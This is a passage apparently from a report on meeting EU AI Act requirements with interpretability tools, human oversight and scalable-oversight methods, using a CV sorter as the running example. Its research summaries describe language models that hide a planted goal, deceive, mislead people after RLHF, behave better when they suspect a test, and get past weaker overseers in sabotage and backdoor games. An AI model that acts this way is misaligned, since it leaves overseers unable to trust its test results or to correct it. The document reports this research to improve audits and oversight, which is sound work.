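It would help if the law or a standard named a preferred method. As a step towards choosing one, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. The ratings covered properties such as faithfulness (whether the explanation reflects what the model does) and stability (whether similar cases get similar explanations), and were weighted by what they judged each article to require. SHAP scored highest for every provision, with 0.84 out of 1 for Articles 13 and 14, 0.80 for Article 86 and 0.76 for the technical documentation.

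Sovrano and colleagues warn against treating these scores as proof, and SHAP's score does not mean that it is 84% compliant. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, the three researchers revised them based on the literature, and each rating is relative to the other nine methods. The ranking held up when the researchers changed the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the ratings. They gave SHAP the top mark for including only inputs that really contribute, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Günther and colleagues that SHAP can mislead users of complex models. The study is more useful for ruling methods out. For instance, LIME got the lowest mark for both stability and resistance to manipulation.

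An assessor can also check too little. Buscemi and colleagues list two explainability tests among their verification activities: verifying that the system explains its outputs with a recognised technique, such as feature attribution, and checking that visual tools highlight the relevant parts of an input. A CV sorter that uses SHAP to explain its outputs could pass the first test even if recruiters misread the SHAP values.

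### Methods that study the model's internals

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer until it produces an answer. Researchers who study a model's internals look for meaning in these numbers. This requires access to the model itself, which a company that rents its language model from a provider usually lacks.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of an input from a model's activations. To build one for the CV sorter, engineers could remove the names from 2,000 CVs, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict each applicant's sex. If the probe was right 85% of the time on new CVs, the activations would contain information about sex even without names. The sorter might not use that information, so the engineers would also have to remove it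 from the activations and see whether the rankings changed.

One advantage of probes is that their error rates can be measured. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, trained probes to recognise deceptive answers from a language model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the test sets.

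Despite those impressive figures, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare enough. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the error rates hold in practice. In 100,000 answers, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers considered the probes too weak to be a robust defence.

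A sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody chose in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, as "gaps in employment". The label is an interpretation, and a feature that responds to career breaks in 20 examples may respond to something else in the next 20.

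Simpler methods have generally done as well as sparse autoencoders, or better, at detecting properties that researchers can define beforehand. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary ones on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, particularly requests unlike those in the training data, and made autoencoders a lower research priority. A firm that wants to know whether its sorter registers an applicant's sex should therefore start with a probe. Autoencoders may be more useful when the firm does not know what to look for.

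Attribution graphs are meant to trace the steps a model takes from one input to one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with more readable features, calculate how strongly each active feature influences later ones, and remove the weak connections. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). The graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

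The method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and each graph covers a single prompt. One graph also showed that a model's explanation of its own working was wrong. When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the procedure children learn at school, but the graph showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. A provider therefore cannot simply put a CV sorter's own explanation for rejecting someone in the file as evidence.

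Results from all these methods could go into the parts of the technical documentation on the system's logic, the interpretation of its outputs and its risks. For each method, the table gives an example of a claim it could support about the CV sorter and a way to test that claim.

| Method | Possible claim | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Experience affected scores in this sample more than any other input, relative to a stated comparison group | Change each input and record the scores |
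| Counterfactual explanation | These rejected applicants would have been shortlisted with two more years of experience | Resubmit the altered applications, with small variations |
| Probe | The activations reveal an applicant's sex with a stated accuracy | Try new CVs, then remove the information and compare the rankings |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature that responds to career breaks lowers scores | Check the label on new CVs, then suppress the feature |
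| Attribution graph | In this application, the career break lowered the score through a feature linked to low commitment | Change that feature and see whether the score moves |

Most of these tests change something and measure the effect. The interpretability method suggests what to change, but most of the evidence comes from the experiment.

### Searching for a planted objective

In the most demanding trials of interpretability methods, teams have had to find a problem that other researchers had hidden. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader's scoring was mistaken. For example, the model learned that the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to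 reveal this goal.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. Some of the successful investigators used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. Since the fourth team had neither the internals nor the data, the result does not show how much interpretability contributed.

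The exercise also does not provide a usable error rate. Even if the three successes counted as independent trials, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, by the same kind of calculation that gives the upper bound for a test without failures. The only model tested had been altered to have a hidden goal, so the exercise cannot show how often such teams would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

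In a larger study, *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that let it question the model without examining its internals. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. A provider should be cautious about applying a detection rate from planted behaviours to a problem that arose by accident.

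### Checking whether good behaviour depends on recognising the test

Interpretability methods have a clearer advantage when a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this, but engineers can look for internal patterns associated with recognising tests, suppress them and run the test again.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a September 2025 report on the model's safety tests, describes such a check. In about 13% of the conversations produced by an automated auditor, the model had remarked that it might be undergoing a test, which cast doubt on its very good results.

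The researchers looked for activation patterns linked to recognising tests by comparing the model's activations on prompts that looked like tests with those on more realistic ones, and by using sparse autoencoders to find related features. They then suppressed these patterns during the safety tests. As a control, they also suppressed unrelated patterns, because interfering with a model can change its behaviour for reasons that have nothing to do with recognising tests. In some cases, suppressing the test-related patterns made the model misbehave more often, although Anthropic reported that it still did no worse than earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model's suspicion of being tested probably explained part of its good behaviour.

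The maker of a CV sorter with access to its language model could do the same with the test that swaps first names. Suppose the ranking normally shifts in 0.2% of pairs but shifts in 2% when the maker suppresses the patterns, while suppressing unrelated patterns has no effect. The maker could no longer rely on the 0.2%. The 2% would not be a reliable estimate of the rate in practice either, because the sorter does not normally run with parts of its activations suppressed. But the maker would know that it needed a more realistic test.

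If the rate stayed at 0.2%, the result would be somewhat more credible. But the engineers might have found only some of the patterns involved, or suppressed them too weakly to affect the rate, so the check is better at showing that an evaluation is misleading than at confirming that it is sound.

### How much weight can the evidence bear?

The same asymmetry affects most interpretability evidence. If engineers find a feature that responds to career breaks, and suppressing it raises the scores of people who took a break, they have found a real effect in the cases they tested. If they search for such a feature and find nothing, the sorter may be fair, or the method may have missed the feature.

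A search that finds no problems should reassure an assessor more if the method detects most of the problems that exist. Suppose the assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the sorter has a hidden bias, and the method never raises false alarms. Finding nothing reduces that chance to about 9% if the method detects 60% of such biases, and to about 1% if it detects 95%. For most internal methods, nobody knows the detection rate on a real product, so an assessor cannot make this calculation with any confidence.

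There is a good case that interpretability is too immature to serve as evidence of compliance. Schnurr points out that researchers have not agreed on what the basic terms mean or worked out how to measure interpretability. Attribution methods give conflicting results, and methods that examine a model's internals often fail or give partial answers. A provider could fill a technical file with impressive diagrams that prove very little, and many assessors would lack the expertise to object.

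But these weaknesses count mainly against using interpretability as the only evidence, or as proof that a problem is absent. Behavioural tests have blind spots too, and a firm can use a SHAP plot that points to career breaks to choose which behavioural test to run next. If that test confirms the bias, SHAP's imperfections hardly matter. Internal checks can also reveal that an evaluation is untrustworthy, which repeating the evaluation might never do. Interpretability results are good enough today to guide testing and cast doubt on other evidence, but not to replace a weak or missing test. A provider that uses them to find a problem should record it as a risk under Article 9.

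Some providers can avoid the difficulty by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few weights. Schnurr warns that such models are often less accurate, though the gap may be small for data in tables, such as income and repayment history. For an additive model, SHAP contributions exactly match the model's own calculation, apart from the choice of comparison group. A bank that scores loans from 15 inputs should at least measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model before relying on explanations of an opaque one. A provider whose CV sorter reads free text has less choice, although it could use a language model only to extract facts from the CVs and then rank the CVs with a simple formula.

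An assessor who receives interpretability evidence first needs a claim precise enough to test, such as "Removing a career break of up to two years changes the score by less than one point in 99% of applications." The assessor can check this claim without SHAP. "SHAP confirms that the sorter is transparent" is too vague to test.

The assessor also needs to know how often the method errs in conditions like the product's. A firm could measure this by training 20 copies of its sorter to penalise career breaks, mixing them with 20 unaltered copies, and asking engineers who do not know which is which to find the biased ones. The engineers' misses and false alarms would show how much to trust their findings on the real sorter. Planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured error rates would probably be too low.

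Finally, someone else must be able to reproduce the result. Sovrano and colleagues gave five of their ten methods the lowest mark for stability, in several cases because the explanation can change from one run to the next. The file should record the model version, the comparison group, the software and its settings, the layer the engineers studied, and how they chose the examples. It should also include the searches that found nothing. With those details, an assessor could pick 50 applications that the provider had not selected, run the method again, and check whether it gives the same explanations.

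## Can scalable oversight satisfy the duty of human oversight?

Scalable oversight can help people carry out the oversight that Article 14 requires, but it cannot replace them, because the article reserves that role for "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. The law does not specify how much an AI assistant may do before the person's role becomes a formality. That depends partly on how the law is worded and partly on how people behave, since a recruiter with a clear explanation, an override button and a good AI assistant can still approve a bad ranking.

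### What Article 14 requires

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14. In the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

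The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely.

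The provider only has to make all this possible. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The maker of the CV sorter can therefore show that a trained recruiter is able to reject a ranking, but not that a supermarket chain will give its recruiters time to do so.

The wording on automation bias is also weak, because it refers only to awareness. If awareness were enough, a recruiter's perfect explanation of automation bias in a training quiz would be good evidence, even if the recruiter then accepted every ranking. The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system supports a stricter reading, under which the provider should find out whether they actually notice errors.

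Remote biometric identification has an extra rule. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a face in a database, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An AI checker cannot count as one of them, since the Act requires natural persons. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

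AI assistance could even weaken this safeguard. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the same misleading hints from an AI assistant cause both reviewers' mistakes, both could confirm up to 10%, the same as one reviewer alone.

Article 14 concerns oversight of a system in use, so scalable oversight during training does not satisfy it. A provider that uses AI critics to train a CV sorter may make it more accurate and less risky, which is relevant to Articles 9 and 15, but this training does not enable recruiters to oversee the sorter.

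Researchers in this field also usually assume that the overseer cannot judge the work unaided, whereas Article 14 assumes that a suitably equipped person can. A recruiter can read a CV and mainly lacks the time to read thousands, so she can check an AI assistant's remarks about any one of them. She would have to trust the assistant much more if it were reviewing 50,000 lines of code that she did not understand.

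### What the draft standard covers

According to DIN, the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment in Germany from August to 7 October 2026. The table of contents DIN has published lists the subjects of the draft's clauses but not their requirements. The examples and suggestions for AI assistance below are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

| Subject in the draft | Example for the CV sorter | Where AI assistance could fit |
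|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A recruiter re-examines some of last month's rankings | Selecting suspicious cases to add to a random sample |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The software holds back a ranking and calls a recruiter | Raising the alert and citing the relevant lines of the CV |
| Continuous monitoring | A member of staff follows the rankings as they appear | Spotting a gradual fall in the share of older applicants |
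| Real-time human intervention is technically infeasible | Unlikely here; a machine that must react in milliseconds is a better example | Stopping the system within limits that people set in advance |
| Testing for automation bias | The firm plants wrong rankings and counts how many recruiters correct | Writing realistic wrong rankings |
| Disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and reaching a safe state | A recruiter restores a rejected applicant to the shortlist | Finding other applicants affected by the same error |

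Several other clauses in the draft concern the overseer's working conditions, including one on the time available to react and another on "overload and conflict". Both matter for AI assistance, because people can end up overseeing a system less effectively with a monitor that raises 400 alerts a day than with one that raises 20.

Alerts also depend on something recognising that help is needed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, lists as a myth the idea that automated systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a summary of the EDPS paper by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that most systems cannot accurately judge their own limits. This is a good reason to use a separate monitor instead of relying on the CV sorter's own confidence score,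 though the monitor will have limits too.

In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend reviewing results only after the system has acted, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. If a system ranks 100,000 job applications a year, spending two minutes checking each one would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. A large employer could afford this, but two minutes may not be enough to notice that a ranking is wrong.

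The guide is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it as the standards develop. The final standard may permit retrospective review only for some risks, or only together with other measures.

The standard's table of contents suggests that it covers automation bias only briefly. The two sub-clauses on the subject, one on awareness and one on testing, begin on the same page as the next clause, so together they take up less than a page. The clause on remote biometric identification takes up more than two pages, with separate parts on the independence and competence of the reviewers. According to DIN, the standard is also not specific to any sector. It may well therefore require a provider to test for automation bias without specifying how many planted errors a recruiter has to catch.

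None of the clause titles mentions AI assistance or automated overseers. The draft calls the people who carry out oversight "designated persons". When oversight was still part of a larger standard, the German technology association VDE reported that the standard would require the instructions for use to state what competence these people need. A provider whose oversight plan depends on an AI assistant should therefore expect to specify what the recruiter must know about both the assistant and the sorter.

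### How to test the overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper by a psychologist, an official of Germany's information security agency and an AI researcher, describes two kinds of test. In the first, an auditor would use a checklist to confirm that the overseers had been trained and told about automation bias, and that there was a stop button. The second is an experiment in which people would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed and corrected bad outputs.

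The checklist is inexpensive and any auditor can use it, but a firm can pass it even if its overseers catch nothing. The seven controls that Buscemi and colleagues list for human oversight have the same weakness. Three of those controls concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, none of which Article 14 mentions.

Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to study human behaviour. Langer and colleagues add that the results may not carry over to another workplace, and that nobody knows how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Some questions, such as whether a ranking was fair, also have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. For a CV sorter, it may make more sense to test a few recruiters early and then use a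 checklist to confirm that customers have kept the conditions under which the recruiters did well.

AESIA describes a practical way to run such a test. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice. In one example from the guide, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA wants this mode confined to test environments, since a planted error in real use could harm someone. However, people who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual.

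The score has to count correct rankings that recruiters reject as well as wrong ones they accept, because a recruiter who rejects every ranking will catch all the errors but make the sorter useless. A small test also gives an imprecise score. If recruiters correct 36 of 50 planted errors (72%), the 95% lower bound on their true rate is only about 60%, and it is lower still if all 50 decisions came from two or three people. People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test in which one ranking in 20 is wrong will probably overstate how well recruiters catch errors at work if only one in 500 is wrong there.

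Logs kept while the system is in use can supply part of the evidence. AESIA advises recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did, which gives an override rate. However, a rate of zero could mean either that the sorter is excellent or that nobody is paying attention.

### An experiment with biased advice

The most relevant large experiment comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates.

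The team first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The team used the results to train models that predicted who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models took account of gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out, which reduced the hiring model's measured accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5%, although the team had no separate test set.

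Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they chose performed well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice came with an explanation that graded each characteristic. The team told those with advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

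| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The warning did not protect applicants. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, and their choices shifted toward whichever they received. But they followed neither model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias.

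This matters for Article 14, which names only over-reliance. If the sorter is less biased than the recruiters, a provider that trains them to distrust it could make hiring less fair. The experiment also suggests that asking people about their preferences is a poor test of how they choose. Of the professionals, 51% said they preferred male applicants, but those without AI tended to choose women.

The setting was artificial. The task was adding numbers rather than a real job, and professionals interviewed afterwards questioned some of the characteristics shown. Paying people for performance also rewarded them for following a model that discriminated, though real employers can create the same incentive. The 13 interviewees tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The JRC's own summary, EU Policy Lab's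 *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), calls for going beyond human checks of AI suggestions. A provider should therefore compare final decisions across groups of applicants, with and without the system, as well as count overrides.

### Debate, critiques and weaker supervisors

If people alone are unreliable overseers, AI assistance might make them better ones. Researchers have tried three main methods.

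In debate, two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Its proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each image. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing those pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

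Early tests of debate with people gave mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found that the debates did not improve people's answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported much better results. Its judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while the debaters could quote from the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, against 60% without any help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

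The people in that experiment could have understood the stories but did not have them. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the judge lacked the text, but when the judge and debaters had the same information, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate is therefore more likely to help a recruiter who has not read a CV than one who has, provided that the assistant quotes the CV and the recruiter can check the quotation.

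In critique, a simpler method, a model lists the faults in a piece of work and a person decides which are real. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022) that people given a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. OpenAI later trained a model to criticise computer code. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that this model also invented bugs, and that people working with it caught about as many real bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer false ones. Critique is the closest research parallel to Article 14 oversight, because the person makes a measurable contribution.

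Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers measure how much of the gap between the two the training closes:

share of gap recovered = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (best possible − weak supervisor)

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI supervised GPT-4 with a model at the level of GPT-2, which is several years older. They measured how much of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential performance was closed. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% with correct labels but reaches 84% with the supervisor's labels, it has closed 24 of the 30 percentage points, or 80% of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5.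 The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

More recent results give reasons for caution as well as hope. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in capability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They rated models on a scale like the one used in chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten games in eleven. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates, but only 13.5% of games that involved spotting a hidden saboteur, 10.0% of attempts to find a backdoor in code, and 9.4% of war games.

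Debate can also help people whose beliefs bias their judgement, which is closer to the situation of a biased recruiter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. Participants were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after talking to one. Sceptical participants improved less than those with mainstream views.

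In 2026, Anthropic had teams of AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods (*Automated Alignment Researchers*). The weak supervisor had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the strong model had four billion. Methods tuned by human researchers recovered 23% of the gap, and the agents' best method recovered 97%. That method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 47% on programming, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training a much larger commercial model.

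Two other findings are relevant to AI monitors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a model on human approval can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. After such training, people with limited time were more likely to accept the model's wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable. A monitor built on the same language model as the CV sorter may therefore miss the sorter's errors.

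Suppose 50 of 1,000 rankings are wrong, and a recruiter who skims all of them finds 20. If a monitor flags 80 rankings, 40 of them wrong, and she checks only those, she finds 36. But she no longer looks at the other 920, so the ten wrong rankings the monitor missed go through, including any she would have caught before. If most of the ten concern applicants over 60, the new arrangement leaves that group with almost no oversight. The provider should include random checks of unflagged rankings in the test, which would reveal this.

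### Does an AI monitor count as human oversight?

The Act could be read as treating an AI monitor as an oversight measure in its own right, only as support for a human overseer, or only as a way to reduce risk under Article 9.

The best argument for treating an AI monitor as an oversight measure comes from Article 14(3), which lets the provider build measures into the system. The law accepts a stop button, which is not a person either. The article also aims to prevent harm, and the JRC experiment shows that people can fail badly at this. If a monitor catches 90% of discriminatory rankings and a tired recruiter catches 30%, it seems perverse to count only the recruiter as oversight.

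But a stop button is useful for oversight because somebody can press it. The measures in Article 14(3) exist so that natural persons can oversee the system, and all five abilities in Article 14(4) belong to people. A monitor that silently blocks bad rankings does not help anyone understand or control the sorter, so it may leave the duty unmet even if it is an excellent safeguard.

On the strictest reading, AI monitors would not count towards the human oversight that Article 14 requires. Supporters of this reading could argue that a monitor is itself an AI system whose errors someone has to notice, and that a provider could otherwise satisfy the law with a second model and an employee who clicks "approve". The Commission's draft guidance offers some indirect support. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it treats several AI systems that form part of a more complex one as a single system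 for high-risk classification. If the same approach applied to Article 14, people would have to oversee the sorter and its monitor together.

This reading goes too far if it excludes every AI tool. Article 14 expressly mentions interpretation tools and human-machine interfaces, and the draft standard has a clause on interventions triggered by alerts. It would be odd if a simple alarm that sounds when a score crosses a fixed limit counted towards oversight and a more accurate AI alarm did not.

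The Act is best read as allowing an AI monitor to be part of an oversight measure to the extent that it helps a person understand, judge or control the system. Whether a monitor qualifies therefore depends more on what happens after it produces a result than on the technology inside it.

| Arrangement | Most plausible legal place |
|---|---|
| The monitor blocks a ranking and nobody reviews it | Risk reduction under Article 9, and perhaps robustness under Article 15 |
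| The monitor flags a ranking, cites the CV, and a recruiter with time and authority decides | Support for human oversight under Article 14 |
| The monitor reports no problem and a recruiter approves the ranking unread | Risk reduction; the approval is very weak evidence of oversight |
| The monitor halts a fast machine, and an engineer investigates before restarting it | Risk reduction for the halt, and human oversight for the limits, the investigation and the restart |

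The last case, in which no human can react in time, is the hardest. An automatic stop may then be the only useful protection. The draft standard's clause on technically infeasible intervention may eventually specify what else a provider has to do. Until then, assuming that a provider can meet Article 14 by proving that people are too slow to intervene would be risky.

No authority has settled whether scalable oversight can satisfy the duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deals only with whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements, but they will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft does treat human oversight as a prerequisite for compliance, not as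 a way to escape the high-risk category. So a company cannot argue that its CV sorter needs no conformity assessment because a recruiter, with or without an AI assistant, makes the final decision.

The national and EU supervisors that have published advice lean towards a real role for people. AESIA wants a human present at some point in the process, and its guide does not discuss AI monitors as overseers. AESIA does say that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be. Taken alone, this could justify relying heavily on AI monitors, but AESIA also holds that a human must remain ultimately responsible for critical decisions.

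The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator, in slides published by the Council of Europe. Its view carries particular weight for AI used by the EU's own institutions, because it is their market surveillance authority and can act as a notified body for certain systems (EDPS, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, 2026). In a May 2026 checklist for these institutions, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high. The checklist also covers whether operators have the authority to override, suspend or disregard automated outputs, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and whether the institution keeps logs and performance indicators. An AI monitor could produce the logs and indicators, but a person must have the authority to override, suspend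 or disregard outputs.

A provider can prepare for either answer. It can record the monitor as a risk-reduction measure under Article 9, along with its miss and false-alarm rates. It can also test recruiters on the same rankings without the monitor, with it, and with a version that sometimes gives wrong advice. It can then compare the recruiters' decisions with those of the monitor alone. If recruiters do better with the monitor than without it and still reject much of its wrong advice, the provider has good evidence that people are overseeing the system. If they do no better than the monitor alone and accept whatever it reports, the monitor may still belong in the risk file, but the provider needs another way to meet Article 14.

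## How are these tools used for general-purpose models, which have no conformity assessment?

A provider can test a CV sorter against its stated purpose, but the language model inside it has no single purpose, since other companies may use it to write software, answer medical questions or run autonomous agents. For the most advanced models, the model provider's duties therefore include evaluations for dangerous capabilities, but no notified body takes part, and the model has no declaration of conformity or CE marking.

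### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Open-source models have some exemptions. The documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, but the article does not specify which tests to run.

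Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with both articles, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

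The duty to evaluate becomes more demanding over time because evaluations must reflect the "state of the art". A set of hacking exercises that challenged the models of 2025 may be trivial for those of 2026, and a provider that still relied on it would learn little and probably fall short of the law. The requirement for "standardised" evaluations is harder to meet, because there is no European standard for them.

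The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties for such models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

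| | Conformity assessment of a high-risk system | Duties for a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One system, in light of its intended purpose | One model, and the harm it could do across many uses |
| Timing | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Throughout the model's life; under the Code, a full assessment before release |
| Assessor | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | The provider and, under the Code, usually external evaluators; the AI Office supervises |
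| Legal effect | The provider can declare conformity, affix the CE marking and sell the system | No certificate or approval; following the Code helps to show compliance |
| Sanction | National fines, for most breaches up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; removal from the market | Commission fines up to the same limits; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

For large companies, the maximum fine in both regimes is the higher of the two amounts. Providers can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve their evidence, so millions of people may already be using it by the time an official finds a weak evaluation.

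### What the Code asks of an evaluation

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the third chapter, on safety and security, which concerns Article 55. A provider that signs this chapter agrees to write a framework for managing systemic risk, assess each model under that framework before release, and send the AI Office a report.

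Every assessment must cover four risks: that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, that it manipulates large numbers of people, and that people lose the ability to direct it or shut it down. The provider must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and public health.

For each of the four, the provider defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and explains which it considers acceptable. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. The Code does not fix the tiers, so the provider sets its own threshold for what is acceptable, much as it would under the draft risk management standard for high-risk systems.

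The Code requires a safety margin, which can change whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a provider decides that a model needs them once it can break into a certain kind of company network in 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 14%. If better tools could plausibly raise its success rate by half within a few months, the provider should plan for 21% and add the safeguards now.

Possible evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it. Evaluators can also use "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a fault, like the one Anthropic trained to please its automated grader. Some of the testing has to be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions will not reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

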